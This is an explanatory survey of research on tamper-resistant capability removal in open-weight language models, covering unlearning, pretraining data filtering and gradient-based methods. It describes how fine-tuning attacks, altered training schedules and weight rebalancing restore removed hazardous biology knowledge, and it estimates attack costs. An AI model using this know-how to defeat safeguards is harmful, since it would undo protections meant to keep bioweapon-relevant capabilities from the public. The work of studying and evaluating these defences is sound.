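The first term averages over different simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which TAR calculates after the attack, on the weights attack(θ). The second term preserves general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation, so as a shortcut TAR calculates the correction for the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

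The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error spike for the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker recovered. Maximising entropy, which rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible words, was more successful and kept working through the whole simulated attack.

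TAR's reported results were far better than those of earlier methods. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, a Llama-3-8B model protected by RMU averaged 64.9 percent on the biology questions, close to the undefended model's 70.5 percent. The TAR model averaged 35.2 percent. However, TAR also lowered scores on the subjects the model was supposed to keep by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some types of fine-tuning still defeated the protection.

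In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then repeated three of the attacks with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range they found, but for all three attacks the best run exceeded 60 percent. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the average over several runs is a poor measure of safety.

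A small change to the training schedule made the attack succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues traced the earlier failures to enormous weight updates in the first few steps, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. This resembles the early explosion that the entropy loss was meant to avoid. TAR had made one way of training unstable, but another could still recover the knowledge.

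The side effects were also worse than the original tests had suggested. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4 percent to 4.8 percent. The model often produced gibberish in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also became more likely to follow harmful instructions on other subjects, perhaps because the new training had overwritten its tendency to refuse.

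These results are two years old, and researchers have proposed many other methods since. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, the situation had changed less than the number of proposals might suggest. They found that attackers could undo standard unlearning within dozens of training steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often reported resistance to thousands of training examples, but the best result that held up when other researchers tested it was several hundred steps (steps are only a rough measure). These methods probably fall short partly because each trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks.

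### Blocking later learning

Gradient sealing, a proposal from September 2026, tries to close the route by which training restores a subject, whatever data the attacker brings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from a simple observation about fine-tuning. Each training step moves the weights according to a gradient, which specifies how much and in which direction to change each one. For a small step, the improvement on the forbidden subject satisfies

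gain ≤ η · K · ‖g‖ + terms of order η².

Here η is the step size, K limits how sharply the score can respond to a change in the weights, and ‖g‖ is the size of the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden subject. The formula does not include the model's current score. Ordinary unlearning only lowers that score, and two models that both score zero can still learn at very different speeds.

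The method makes g smaller by exploiting the network's many gates, which are units that pass a number u through a curve that is almost flat when u is strongly negative. The strength of the training signal passed back through a gate depends on the curve's slope at u, so a gate on the flat part passes back almost nothing.

To find the gates that matter, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and records which gates become more active. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights, and trains with a loss that includes

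L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)².

The threshold τ is negative, and a selected gate incurs a penalty only while its u is above τ. Two other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal ones.

On the WMDP biology questions, the sealed model scored 34.1 percent after 125 attack steps, against 65.4 for the undefended model and 34.8 for one protected by plain RMU. RMU did slightly better than sealing on the other two biology measures that Li, Wang and colleagues used. However, Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU version of the same Zephyr model with ten examples, and Tamirisa and colleagues had also found RMU easy to undo. The most likely explanation is that the attack, which ran for only 150 steps at a single setting, was too weak to separate a strong defence from a poor one. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much sealing adds.

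Other tests checked whether sealing can prevent new learning, using facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. Sealing did best or second best in 34 of 36 comparisons, though often by small margins. The most worrying results came from the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B. When the attacker had the same examples as the defender, sealing cut the score at the fifth checkpoint from 90.9 to 45.1. But when the attacker had different examples about the same authors, as a real attacker nearly always will, the sealed model scored 92.9, slightly more than the undefended one.

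The seal is also only partial, so an attacker can still use most of the training signal. In a smaller Qwen model, the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 24 percent on the forbidden subject and by 11 percent on text the model was supposed to handle normally.

### Reflection's tests on harmless subjects

In November 2026, Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection reported the broadest recent test of removal methods. They experimented on public models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and skills. They wanted a method that a developer could apply to a finished model, that would survive an attack, and that would leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

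With geography, Proud and Fram tried RMU in 24 settings on two Qwen3 models. All 24 damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed, and even the deepest edits did not erase the facts. In those runs, the models ranked the correct completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 percent of the time. Yet when asked about each candidate as a yes-or-no question, they gave the highest probability of "Yes" to the true answer for every fact tested. The copies that had refused all 159 geography questions were also better at recognising correct answers than at giving them.

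They chose Perl programming as the skill to remove. They measured performance by running the model's programs, because a damaged model can keep writing plausible Perl long after its code has stopped working. A removal counted as clean if the model lost at least about half of its Perl performance, its success rates in Python and Bash each fell by less than 10 percentage points, and its general text prediction stayed nearly intact.

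RMU applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B was hard to control. In one closely watched run, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly for hundreds of steps, then fell from 45.5 percent to 11.4 percent in six steps. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much of its Bash ability before its Perl ability fell to the target. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material the model was meant to retain, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

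Editing a single layer was gentler and removed the capability cleanly in all five runs, although Proud and Fram chose the stopping points afterwards. All five models then regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples.

That may not mean the models had retained the ability to write Perl. They could still write Python and Bash, so they may have needed only a few examples to relearn it. Whether the skill was retained or relearned matters for understanding the failure, but it makes little difference to a developer, since the skill comes back either way. Dangerous biology is also closely related to ordinary biology, which developers want their models to keep.

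Very gentle edits can also be lost when a model is released. Developers often train with precise numbers and release the weights in a more compact format, which rounds them. A change of less than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight can vanish in the rounding. With two of the unlearning methods, the effects were 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the released copies than in the models during training. Rounding can erase an attacker's changes too, but it offers no real defence, because although the gentlest recovery attack lost 82 percent of its gains, somewhat stronger ones kept almost all of theirs.

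Proud and Fram tried to avoid edits that were too broad or too weak by first finding where a model stores knowledge of a subject. None of the four methods they tried clearly beat an untargeted edit. One lowered accuracy on film directors from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 before it began to damage neighbouring film facts. Another seemed to make the removed knowledge hard to recover, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features, so the search may have contributed nothing.

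They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". The models were small, many of the experiments were exploratory, and the capabilities tested, such as recalling capital cities and writing Perl, are unlike those needed for a weapons programme. Knowledge might be easier or harder to separate in a larger model. Still, the successful attacks are stronger evidence than the failed ones, because a failed attack might have worked with more resources, while eight examples were enough for a successful one.

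### A higher price as the goal

Defenders can fairly object that much of this criticism holds them to a standard they never set. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. Casper and colleagues say that practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, and Proud and Fram also aim to raise the cost of recovery. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes, where a TL-15 label certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is still useful even though a thief with a whole night could open it. A weak safeguard may also stop ordinary users from accidentally removing protections when they fine-tune a model for something harmless.

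The comparison with a safe is a good one, but a safe's buyer knows how long it will hold and can arrange for a guard to come by in time. Nobody can guard an open-weight model after its release, and ratings of how well capability removal withstands attack have so far tended to fall when someone else repeats the test.

The prices are also very low. A safeguard that made the $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo a thousand times as expensive would have raised its cost to only $200. Going from dozens of steps to several hundred is roughly a tenfold improvement. By the formula given earlier, a tenfold rise in the cost of the cheapest route delays an attacker by only a few years, and not at all if the attacker can already afford the new price.

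Newer training objectives may do better. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes tamper resistance as an unsolved problem, and says existing methods for it reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks and for much longer. Proud and Fram plan to try breaking the links between the steps of a dangerous task, which might preserve the individual facts that legitimate users need. They also want to combine deeper edits with repairs to the abilities those edits damage.

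Casper and colleagues also suggest that methods applied after training may face fundamental limits. Proud and Fram attribute part of their difficulty in locating knowledge to pretraining, which scatters related concepts across shared weights. The strongest alternatives intervene earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtering the pretraining data resisted fine-tuning better than later unlearning did, and that actively suppressing the subject during pretraining resisted it better still.

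## Keeping capabilities out during pretraining

Data filtering removes text about an unwanted subject before training begins, so the model has little to learn it from. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take longer than uncovering knowledge that is still in the weights after unlearning. But the developer has to choose what to leave out before paying for pretraining, when nobody can yet test what the finished model can do.

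Filtering is also hard to do well. A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, so the checking has to be automatic and use little compute. The filter has to catch enough that the model doesn't learn the dangerous subject, without removing so much that the model also loses ordinary biology or chemistry.

### A word list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The team came from the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

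Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats. The researchers kept only terms that were fairly specific to those papers, but the list is still broad enough to include "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the training data.

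The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each document flagged by the word list contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed any document for which this estimate was above about 1 percent.

This arrangement takes little computation because the word search runs on ordinary processors and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the collection. Building the filter and applying it to all the data added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train one model.

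O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final part with more scientific text. The weak filter used the classifier only in the final part, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once.

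The strong filter discards a lot of harmless material. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

### What the filtered models still knew

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test described earlier. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on it, so they first dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

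They also made a fill-in version, in which the model is never shown the four options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing scores 25 percent on either version.

| Training data | Fill-in version | Multiple choice | Average of four general tests |
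|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in version, the model with the strong filter did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, it stayed about 10 points above chance, perhaps because the answer options contain some clues. To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to the test format, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents that did not contain the unwanted biology. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

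O'Brien and colleagues report no damage to unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered the average score on general tests by about half a point, and the weak filter raised it by nearly two, mostly because of one test that involves predicting the last word of a passage. Scores vary enough between models that a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

The experiment also started from a fairly low baseline. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in version, because the researchers had stopped improving it once it reached 50 percent on the public test. A frontier model has far more knowledge and reasons much better, so a filter that works on a small model may leave a frontier model with more knowledge it can use.

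### Retraining the filtered models

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the unwanted subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved at the subject but remained "well below" the unfiltered one, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few hundred steps, so this was a more than tenfold improvement. Later work has challenged how far the resistance extends.

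Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing about the unwanted subject, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a model's activations when it starts to give a harmful answer.

One attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with false information, and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. They hoped that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. The false documents often raised the model's test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

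The attack would cost far less than pretraining. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 H100-hours, or roughly $43,000 at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. If fine-tuning runs at the same speed, the attack's 305 million tokens would cost about $24. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" and note that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little.

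They expect attackers to struggle most with finding good training text. WMDP was already expensive to make, and a collection of hazardous material would take more expertise than a harmless proxy. If they are right, most of the cost of recovering the capability is in the data, and cheaper chips will do little to reduce it. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it. Training a model this small from scratch costs only $43,000 plus the cost of data, so a better safeguard could not add much protection.

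Filtering probably works better for some capabilities than others. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text could make models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, than on rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, which take no special knowledge. By this reasoning, hacking should be harder to filter out than virology, because it builds on the programming skills that developers most want to keep. O'Brien calls removing hacking ability without harming ordinary software work "plausibly difficult", but had expected the same of biology.

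### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers have also published experiments, with less striking results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from simple searches for dangerous names to a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what counted as harmful. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

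Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent in the best case. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model had beaten guessing by 8.7 points and filtering removed 2.9 of them. Performance on general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost points.

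Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. They therefore scanned everything with a small fine-tuned model and tried Sonnet as a second check on the documents it flagged. With the second check, the trained model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining text. Developers therefore can't choose a filter by its accuracy alone, and have to train models on the filtered data to measure the filter's effect.

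OpenAI's result was less favourable still. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with a hazardous-material filter it had already used for GPT-4o, and also cut several collections of biology text roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, so o4-mini should have been better at biology if the cut had worked. The researchers trained o4-mini not to refuse, compared the two models, and found them about equal. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

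O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with the positive results. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI tested much milder filtering. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model can still learn most of them from half of the text. The word list in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, caught nearly all the relevant documents in its test. OpenAI also compared two separately developed models that may differ in many other ways, whereas the other two teams trained matched models. Wallace and colleagues point out that if halving the biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting the other half back.

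Comparing two closely matched frontier models, one of them trained on thoroughly filtered data, would answer the question much better, but training them would be extremely expensive. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* needed a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that large AI companies could afford such work but avoid revealing how they pretrain their models.

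### Removing words instead of documents

When one paragraph of a long article is dangerous, a document filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. Keeping it can be a problem because models can learn from short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents, so they built a filter that classifies each token separately.

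The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. One version of the filter leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. A stricter version also replaces each one with a blank marker. In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

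Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and L is the model's loss, or prediction error, on medical text. C₀(L) is the smaller amount of computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the stricter token filter. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

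The filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, lost a little biology knowledge, and kept its other abilities. It answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model knows at release. An attacker can restore the missing knowledge with far less effort than one might expect from that figure, because fine-tuning uses concentrated medical text and the filtered model already has a good command of language. In Rathi and Radford's test, undoing the stricter token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that replaces activations with noise. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over its own baselines.

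A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if its training data was filtered to remove that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the stricter token filter refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused harmless requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers think that refusal in this case only requires a model to recognise text unlike anything it has trained on. That would explain why their filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, which would make it hard to train them to refuse questions about infectious disease but not neurology.

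### Reserving part of the network

Every filter lets some unwanted text through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) proposes a way to limit the damage by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns. The method, selective gradient masking, builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024), which used different training text to update different parts of a network.

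The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and then treats text according to its label:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text can change any of the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes whatever the model stored there.

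The method's main advantage is that much of the biology text the labelling missed still ends up affecting the reserved weights, which the developer deletes. Once these weights begin to specialise in biology, a passage about biology tends to change them more than other text does, even without a label.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

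They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed its biology capabilities. At any given level of general performance, this model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles, even those trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. The method reduced training efficiency by the equivalent of about 5 percent of the training computation.

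The removal was no more durable than with strict filtering. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for a filter that removed only the biology articles and 13 million for RMU. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the collection's 3.7 billion tokens, so the attacker had to supply about two thirds as much biology text as the collection contained.

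A single training run also produces two models, a full version for trusted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer would have to guard the full version closely, because anyone who stole it would have the capability without retraining.

The method works less well on a model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts it to pretrained mixture-of-experts models, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can delete. With the masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4 percent on WMDP after the deletion. The rule keeps new learning out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already stored in them, so the adapted method needs two more mechanisms to move that knowledge out.

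### Training against the removed text

A model trained on filtered data can still learn something about the unwanted subject from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, counters this by training the model to be bad at predicting some of the documents the filter removed.

Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20 percent of the text, from a set of educational web pages and trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights on the rest. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text as the material to train against.

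Leaving out the details of how training software scales each step, the procedure alternates between two updates:

- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(removed text)

As before, θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. An ordinary step improves predictions by moving the weights against the gradient, so a suppression step moves them along it to make predictions of medical text worse. Training includes one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones, and c multiplies the size of that step by 3 for the largest model and by 5 for the others.

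Raising the loss this way after training tends to damage the whole model. But during pretraining, the ordinary training steps keep repairing the damage outside medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other, more elaborate objectives on their smallest model, such as making it spread its predictions evenly, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

They measured recovery by how much text from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, a model had to train on before it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with 1.03 billion weights. The last column shows how much worse each model did than the unfiltered one on biology questions, which the filtered models were supposed to keep answering well.

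| Method | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Compared with filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

DETER multiplied the retraining needed to recover the removed capability by about 20, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did. But that retraining still took only 0.010 percent as many tokens as pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that no method they tested withstood the whole attack.

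Document filtering lasted only 0.10 million tokens here, against 85 to 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Much of the difference is probably because the unfiltered model in the DETER study had no extra training on PubMed, so an attacked model could catch up to it partly by learning how PubMed articles are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the models had already learned the style of the text.

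Medical questions are a better guide to what a model knows, and DETER's advantage on them was mixed. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08 percent of the pretraining tokens. Afterward, the DETER models were still worse at medicine than the document-filtered models, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. By this measure, DETER had lost most of the ninefold lead over token filtering shown in the table. The two methods could be combined, but Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried this.

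The study shows that a test before fine-tuning can make removal look much more effective than it is. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients to smooth out its steps. When ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, the model seemed far more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of that extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of a fine-tuning attack. Its knowledge of biology was also much worse. Keeping separate records avoided most of the damage to biology and, in the larger of the two models compared, also made the removal harder to undo.

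### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Developers have already used filtering in Evo 2, an open-weight biological model that learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the model could not help anyone design a human pathogen. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, requests for sequences from viruses that infect humans produced only random DNA.

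Later fine-tuning partly restored the missing performance. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that the fine-tuned model did better on some prediction tasks involving viruses absent from its training data, though it remained well behind an existing specialised tool. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the fine-tuning took little computation, and that the model had some of the excluded knowledge even without it.

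Filtering may be weaker for genome models than for language models because related organisms share many patterns in their DNA, so a genome model can learn something about an excluded group from the groups that remain. A language model is less likely to work out a specific laboratory finding from text that never mentions it. It is unclear how much danger the recovered performance adds, since Black and colleagues tested how well the model predicts the properties of viruses, not whether it can design a working one.

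## Measuring how hard a removal is to undo

Researchers measure how long a removal lasts in training steps, examples, tokens or computation, and the same safeguard can look strong in one unit and weak in another. The formula for protection time uses a cost in dollars, which researchers rarely report. The dollar cost of a successful attack is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide when a capability has really come back and whether a cheaper attack would have worked.

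### Steps, examples and tokens

Whoever runs the training decides how much text goes into each step. O'Brien and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens per step to pretrain their filtered models, but at most 32,768 per step to attack the finished models. Their 10,000 attack steps therefore contained about as much text as 73 steps of pretraining.

Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their TAR models for up to 500 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for 10,000. But according to a comparison that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, the attacks on TAR used up to 128 examples per step, against 16 in their own. Multiplying steps by examples per step gives at most 64,000 for the attacks on TAR and 160,000 for the attack on the filtered models, so the difference could be as small as 2.5 times rather than 20. Both totals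 measure how long the researchers kept attacking, and the safeguards may have failed well before they stopped.

Proud and Fram count the distinct examples an attacker needs, such as the eight that restored half of a model's lost Perl ability. This count is useful when good examples are scarce. It is a poor guide to how much computation the attacker needs, because an attacker can train on the same examples many times.

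None of these units includes failed attempts. In one set of recovery attacks, Proud and Fram tried 20 combinations of step size and number of examples, with three runs of each. Only 13 combinations gave a measurable recovery in all three runs. Glarou and Jaggi also searched over step sizes and reported the fastest result for each model. Reporting the fastest result is the right way to test a safeguard, but an attacker who doesn't know the best setting has to run the search too.

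Tokens are easier to convert into a price. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Dividing the compute by a chip's speed gives the hours of chip time needed, and multiplying those hours by the hourly rent gives the cost in dollars.

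### A nine-hour attack

The longest attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights, so it took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, the attack would take just under nine hours on one chip. At $2.74 an hour, it would cost about $24, the same as the earlier estimate, which assumed the attack ran at the speed of the original training.

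At that speed the attack would take 8.7 hours, because it used 0.055 percent as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues actually ran their chips at 56 percent of full speed in pretraining, but their software repeated some of the arithmetic to save memory, and the two differences nearly cancel.

Some estimates put the cost of the same attack at about $200 rather than $24, though almost anyone could afford either amount. A less efficient set-up, a more expensive chip or failed attempts could explain part of the difference. Eight runs at $24 each, for example, would cost $192.

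However, neither figure is the price of getting the full capability back, because the filtered models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered one when the attack ended. Full recovery by the same method would have cost more than $24, but a different attack might cost less. The recovery cost depends on the cheapest attack anyone can find, and a failed attack cannot establish that minimum, however long it runs.

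The measured difficulty of undoing a removal depends partly on the training text. O'Brien and colleagues usually attacked with a collection of scientific papers, but they also tried the 80,000 documents their classifier rated most relevant among those their filter had removed. At 150 million tokens, the removed documents worked less well than the papers. The experts who wrote the WMDP questions had drawn them from those same papers, so the papers suited the test unusually well. A real attacker would have no such collection prepared for the task.

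O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle and suggest that assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps a thousand times as much as the computing. But this cost becomes a much weaker barrier over time, because an attacker can reuse the data on every later model or share it, whereas computing time has to be bought again for each attack.

### Identical models that learn at different speeds

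Even with the same data and number of training steps, the speed of recovery depends on how a model's weights are arranged. Consider a model with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a × b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input but learn at different speeds. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and vice versa, so a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second model's output therefore changes about fifty times as much in response to the same example.

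Large language models contain many pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Anyone who has the weights can rebalance such a pair without changing the model's answers.

Rosati and colleagues (the October 2026 study of information and tamper resistance) use this fact to show that missing information cannot guarantee slow recovery. Suppose γ measures how much information about a dangerous subject a model contains, and B(γ) is the number of attack steps that this measurement supposedly guarantees. Rebalancing the weights leaves γ unchanged, so the guarantee has to hold for every rebalanced version of the model:

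B(γ) ≤ min τ(g(θ)), over all rebalancings g.

Here θ is the released weights, g(θ) is a rebalanced version of them, and τ is the number of steps the attack needs. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed τ for the version that the attack recovers fastest.

The one-step recovery mentioned earlier shows how short that time can be. The input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a × x, where a is the parameter being trained. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it outputs 0 every time, which gives no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single gradient descent step with step size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

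The model in this example stores no trace of the task, but its input makes the task trivial to learn. A filtered language model could be in a similar but milder position. Although its training data excluded the dangerous subject, the ordinary biology it learned may make that subject easier to learn.

### Testing the filtered models again

Rosati and colleagues then applied the argument to the published models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one for 293 steps on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio, and held out 100 other questions to test whether the learning carried over. They also rebalanced copies of both models to make the filtered one learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. The table gives the median number of steps and average scores over three runs.

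| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the faster copy of the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slowed copy of the unfiltered model, which still had all its biology knowledge, took longer to retrain than the filtered model. A developer could therefore make an ordinary model look tamper-resistant without removing any knowledge, and an attacker who noticed could reverse the change in one pass through the weights.

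In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged. Their experiment is too limited to show that. A model can memorise its training questions, so the held-out questions are the better test. On those, the faster filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 6 points, much less than the original gap of 14.7 points. But with only 100 questions, and scores that varied by several points between runs, the remaining gap could plausibly be zero or twice as large.

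A more serious problem is that they never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. If rebalancing also speeds up the unfiltered model's learning, some of the gap will reopen.

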